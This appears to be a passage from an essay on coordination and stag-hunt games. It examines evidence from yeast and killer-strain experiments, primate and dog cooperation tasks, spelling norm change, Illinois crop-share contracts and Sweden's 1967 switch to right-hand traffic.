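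Braga and colleagues give invertase production as a natural example of a coordination game. In their account, making the enzyme is advantageous only when the share of producers exceeds a critical frequency, so a population ends up with either all producers or none. The only work they cite for this is a 2009 paper by Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden. But in most cases in that paper, producers mixed with "cheaters" that made no invertase reached an equilibrium where both survived. Gore and colleagues called the game a snowdrift game in their title.

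The result follows from the 1% of the sugar that each producer captures. A producer among cheaters keeps this small share while the cheaters get almost none, so the producer grows faster (S > P). Among many producers, sugar is plentiful and a cheater grows faster because it doesn't use resources to make the enzyme (T > R).

A researcher can decide between the two readings by adding a few producers to a culture of cheaters. The producers' share should fall if the game is a coordination game and rise if it is a snowdrift game. The researcher also has to vary the number of cells separately from the share of producers, because yeast on sucrose does have a threshold in cell numbers.

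Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, found a survival threshold by starting 60 cultures with different densities and shares of producers. They diluted each culture 667-fold every day for five days, or about 50 generations. Cultures that started with enough cells survived and approached a mixture with about 9% producers. Cultures that started with too few died out, although their share of producers rose as they collapsed. Even a culture of only producers died out if it was too sparse, because the cells could not release enough sugar.

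A sparse culture fails like a hunt with too few hunters, but selection does not favour cheaters while the culture is failing. An observer who recorded only which cultures survived could easily mistake this for a stag hunt. The coordination reading may have arisen this way, though Braga and colleagues write about frequency, not density.

Cheaters barely reduced the number of cells, with about 58,000 per microlitre in mixed cultures and 60,000 in cultures of producers alone, but they made the cultures much more fragile. When Sanchez and Gore diluted cultures 32,000-fold on a single day, all six producer cultures recovered and all six mixed cultures died out. Comparing only the usual number of cells in each kind of culture would have missed most of the benefit of cooperation.

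### Yeast strains that poison each other

Another yeast experiment did find a threshold in the share. Giometto, Nelson and Murray (2021), in *Antagonism between killer yeast strains as an experimental model for biological nucleation dynamics*, engineered two strains that each released a toxin deadly to the other strain but harmless to its own. They derived this equation for the share f of the first strain:

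df/dt = f(1 − f)[r₁f − r₂(1 − f)]

Here r₁ and r₂ measure how strongly each strain poisons the other. This is the replicator equation with a threshold of r₂/(r₁ + r₂). Giometto and colleagues could adjust both strengths by adding galactose or copper. They estimated r₁ and r₂ by letting each strain compete with a harmless one, and from these estimates they correctly predicted the thresholds when the two killer strains competed. At one setting, where the threshold was close to one half, some cultures that started near it moved towards the first strain and others towards the second.

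On a solid surface, the threshold was a minimum starting area. Giometto and colleagues placed droplets of the stronger strain on a lawn of the weaker one and moved the colonies to fresh plates every 48 hours. Every patch that began smaller than 12 square millimetres died out, and all but one of the larger patches survived and eventually expanded. The cells in the exception had become weaker killers, probably through a mutation.

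The experiment qualifies as a coordination game but not as a stag hunt. Each strain does well among its own kind, but Giometto and colleagues could detect no difference in growth rate between any pair of strains, so neither uniform population is better off than the other (R = P in the notation used here). The stronger strain is risk-dominant but not payoff-dominant.

*Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* describes advantages that grow with frequency as rare in evolution experiments with microbes, and traces them to a few known mechanisms, including the viruses that give some wild yeasts their toxins. One likely case in nature is the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose strains fight when they meet. According to *Social selection within aggregative multicellular development drives morphological evolution*, these strains live in a fine patchwork, probably because the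 locally common strain tends to win. This is not a stag hunt, but the patches resemble the local conventions that form when players interact with neighbours on a ring.

### Stag hunts with primates and dogs

Researchers have turned the stag hunt into food tasks for several animals. *Some dogs can find the payoff-dominant outcome in the Assurance game* sums up the results for five primate species in the stag hunt, which it calls the Assurance game. Humans, chimpanzees, rhesus macaques and capuchin monkeys eventually reached the better outcome, and squirrel monkeys did not. Capuchins succeeded by matching their partner's choice and failed when they could not see it, while macaques succeeded whether or not they could see it. The only chimpanzees that succeeded had long experience of cognitive tests. In another version of the task, one chimpanzee regularly moved first towards the stag option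 and the other followed.

Seeing the partner's choice makes the game much easier. In the main stag hunt, an animal that sees its partner choose stag gets 4 by matching and 3 by choosing hare. If its partner reliably follows, the animal that moves first doesn't have to guess the partner's choice. In *Anything for a cheerio* (Robinson, Martínez and colleagues, 2021), capuchins also chose one after the other, and they coordinated consistently even when the payoffs were unequal. These results show that animals can respond to a choice they see, but not that they would risk choosing stag without seeing what their partner chose.

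Some dogs reached the better outcome in the assurance game, but *Pet dogs prefer to work alone than to engage in a challenging cooperative task with conspecifics* reports that dogs avoided a harder joint task.

#### Capuchins that chose their own partners

Baruah, Call and Seed (September 2026), in *Cooperation in brown capuchin monkeys*, reported a version of the stag hunt in which whole groups took part and nobody assigned partners. They tested two groups at Edinburgh Zoo, of 22 and 18 monkeys. Each group had six one-hour sessions with four "hare" boxes, which one animal could open for peanuts and maize flakes, and one "stag" box, which held grapes and apple. The stag box opened only if two animals pressed levers at opposite ends at the same time.

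| | East group | West group |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 22 | 18 |
| Animals that cooperated at least once | 14 | 13 |
| Successful joint episodes | 306 | 54 |
| Episodes per one-hour session | 51 | 9 |
| Most episodes for any one animal | 143 | 27 |

Baruah and colleagues had earlier measured each pair's tolerance by how closely the two monkeys would feed together at boxes of food. In both groups, more tolerant pairs were more likely to cooperate at the stag box. How often two monkeys spent time close together in daily life did not significantly predict whether they would cooperate. Monkeys that approached new objects quickly took part more, and in the East group juveniles took part more than adult females. The West group had no juveniles, and its hierarchy was changing during the study, so the gap between the groups (306 versus 54) has several possible causes.

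The East monkeys pressed the stag lever more often with a partner present than alone (3.3 presses per session against 2.4) and the hare lever less often (6.8 against 10.3). The West monkeys showed no such difference. This suggests that the East monkeys were somewhat sensitive to what each box required, but they may also have been reacting to company or learning from repeated success.

Tolerance here affects who meets whom, because two animals that cannot stand near each other's food never reach the two levers together. Tolerant pairs therefore have more chances to learn what pressing together yields. In that respect the result resembles the simulations in which stag hunters do better once they can find each other. Baruah and colleagues did not vary how many animals were already using the stag box, so the result does not reveal a threshold. They note that they did not design the task to study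 how animals choose based on payoffs.

#### What a trained pair leaves out

Experiments with trained pairs are even further from testing how cooperation evolves in populations. The trainer teaches both animals what the stag option yields, so neither has to discover it among partners who all choose hare. The same two animals usually play together many times, so each can learn to rely on the other. Selection is also absent, because an animal that earns little food stays in the experiment. Finally, the share of stag players in a pair can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too few values to locate a threshold.

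A better test would start with many groups and train a different share of the animals in each to use the stag box. Researchers could then occasionally replace some animals with untrained newcomers and see which groups kept cooperating.

### Spelling changes, with and without a ruling

In *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018) tracked 2,541 spelling and word norms in English and Spanish through about five million texts published between 1800 and 2008. In their model, a writer is committed to one form with probability c. Any other writer follows an institution's recommendation with probability γ, and otherwise picks a form in proportion to its current use. Each year, the share of the new form therefore closes a fraction 1 − (1 − c)(1 − γ) of its remaining distance to equilibrium.

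| What drove the change | Norms | Fitted γ | Part of the distance closed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings by the Royal Spanish Academy, such as *cuando* for *quando* | 23 | 0.2 | 20% |
| American dictionaries, such as *center* for *centre* | 900 | 0.02 | 2.3% |
| No ruling: Spanish verb ending *-ra* for *-se* | 1,571 | Almost 0 | 0.5% |
| No ruling: American expressions such as *garbage* for *rubbish* | 46 | Almost 0 | 0.2% |

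The academy's rulings took effect quickly, and equally so whether the year's sample contained 59 books or 2,774. But on average the new spelling already had 42% of uses in the year of the ruling, so the academy was partly confirming a change already under way. In the fitted model, the new spelling reaches 90% about nine years later.

Without a ruling, usage hardly became more concentrated on one form. The *-ra* ending rose from about 20% of uses at the start of the nineteenth century to about 80% two centuries later, but the sum of squared shares is 0.68 at both dates because one form had replaced the other as the more common one.

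The model fits the spelling data closely, but it includes no reward for matching other writers. Its writers copy each form in proportion to its use, which favours neither the common form nor the rare one, so a committed share of half a per cent can slowly win. In the tipping experiments, where people picked the name most common among their recent partners, a minority had to make up about a quarter of the group to win. The spelling data are therefore not evidence that writers faced a threshold. If matching does benefit writers, the case is a plain coordination problem rather than a stag hunt, because the two forms are about equally good once everyone uses them.

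### Crop shares in Illinois

Under a cropshare contract, a tenant farms someone else's land and the two divide the harvest. *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* (2000) notes that almost all accounts, in both rich and poor countries, find that the shares are simple fractions such as one-half, three-fifths or two-thirds. These shares vary little with land quality, the wages a tenant could earn elsewhere or the riskiness of the harvest.

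Young and Burke (2001), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, found the same excess uniformity in survey data from Illinois. In their model, landowners and tenants renegotiate from time to time, weighing the expected return against conformity with local practice. The model predicts patches of nearly uniform terms with abrupt changes at the borders, and they report that the survey data fit this prediction. In an earlier working paper, Young and Burke (2000) explain that such a standard lasts because it shapes what people expect to be fair.

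The Illinois terms came from private choices, without a decree. A survey taken at one time cannot show how quickly they became uniform. The abrupt borders are better evidence of convention than the uniformity. If land and wages change gradually across a border where the terms jump, farming conditions alone do not explain the jump. In 2009 the economists Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck offered a rival explanation for the uniformity, arguing that limited variation in shares is the best response to the problem of motivating tenants when farming needs several inputs.

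Even if custom explains the pattern, the contracts are not a stag hunt, because tenants and landowners prefer different conventions. If a harvest is worth 300, an equal split gives each side 150, while a two-thirds share for the tenant gives the tenant 200 and the landowner 100. Neither convention is better for both sides unless it also increases the harvest.

### Sweden changes sides

Swedes voted by 83% to 15.5% in a 1955 referendum to keep driving on the left. Parliament approved a switch to the right anyway in 1963, and the whole country changed sides at 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967. Drivers could hardly have switched gradually on their own, since the first to do so would have met oncoming traffic.

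Driving on the right had advantages for Sweden. Its neighbours Norway and Finland already did so, and more than nine in ten Swedish drivers had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking on narrow roads dangerous when keeping left. If two drivers who both keep right each get a payoff of 1, two who both keep left get 0, and two who disagree get −1,000, then keeping right is the better choice only when more than 1,000/2,001 of drivers, just under half, do so. The better convention is therefore also very slightly risk-dominant, but almost half of all drivers would have to switch at once before anyone else gained by following.

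These payoffs make driving a coordination problem. As in the stag hunt, there are two possible conventions, one somewhat better than the other, but neither action is safe in the way that hunting hare is. A driver who keeps left among drivers who keep right is in as much danger as one who keeps right among drivers who keep left. The decree changed what people expected without changing these payoffs. Every driver knew when the others would switch, so each had a reason to switch too, including those who had voted against the change.
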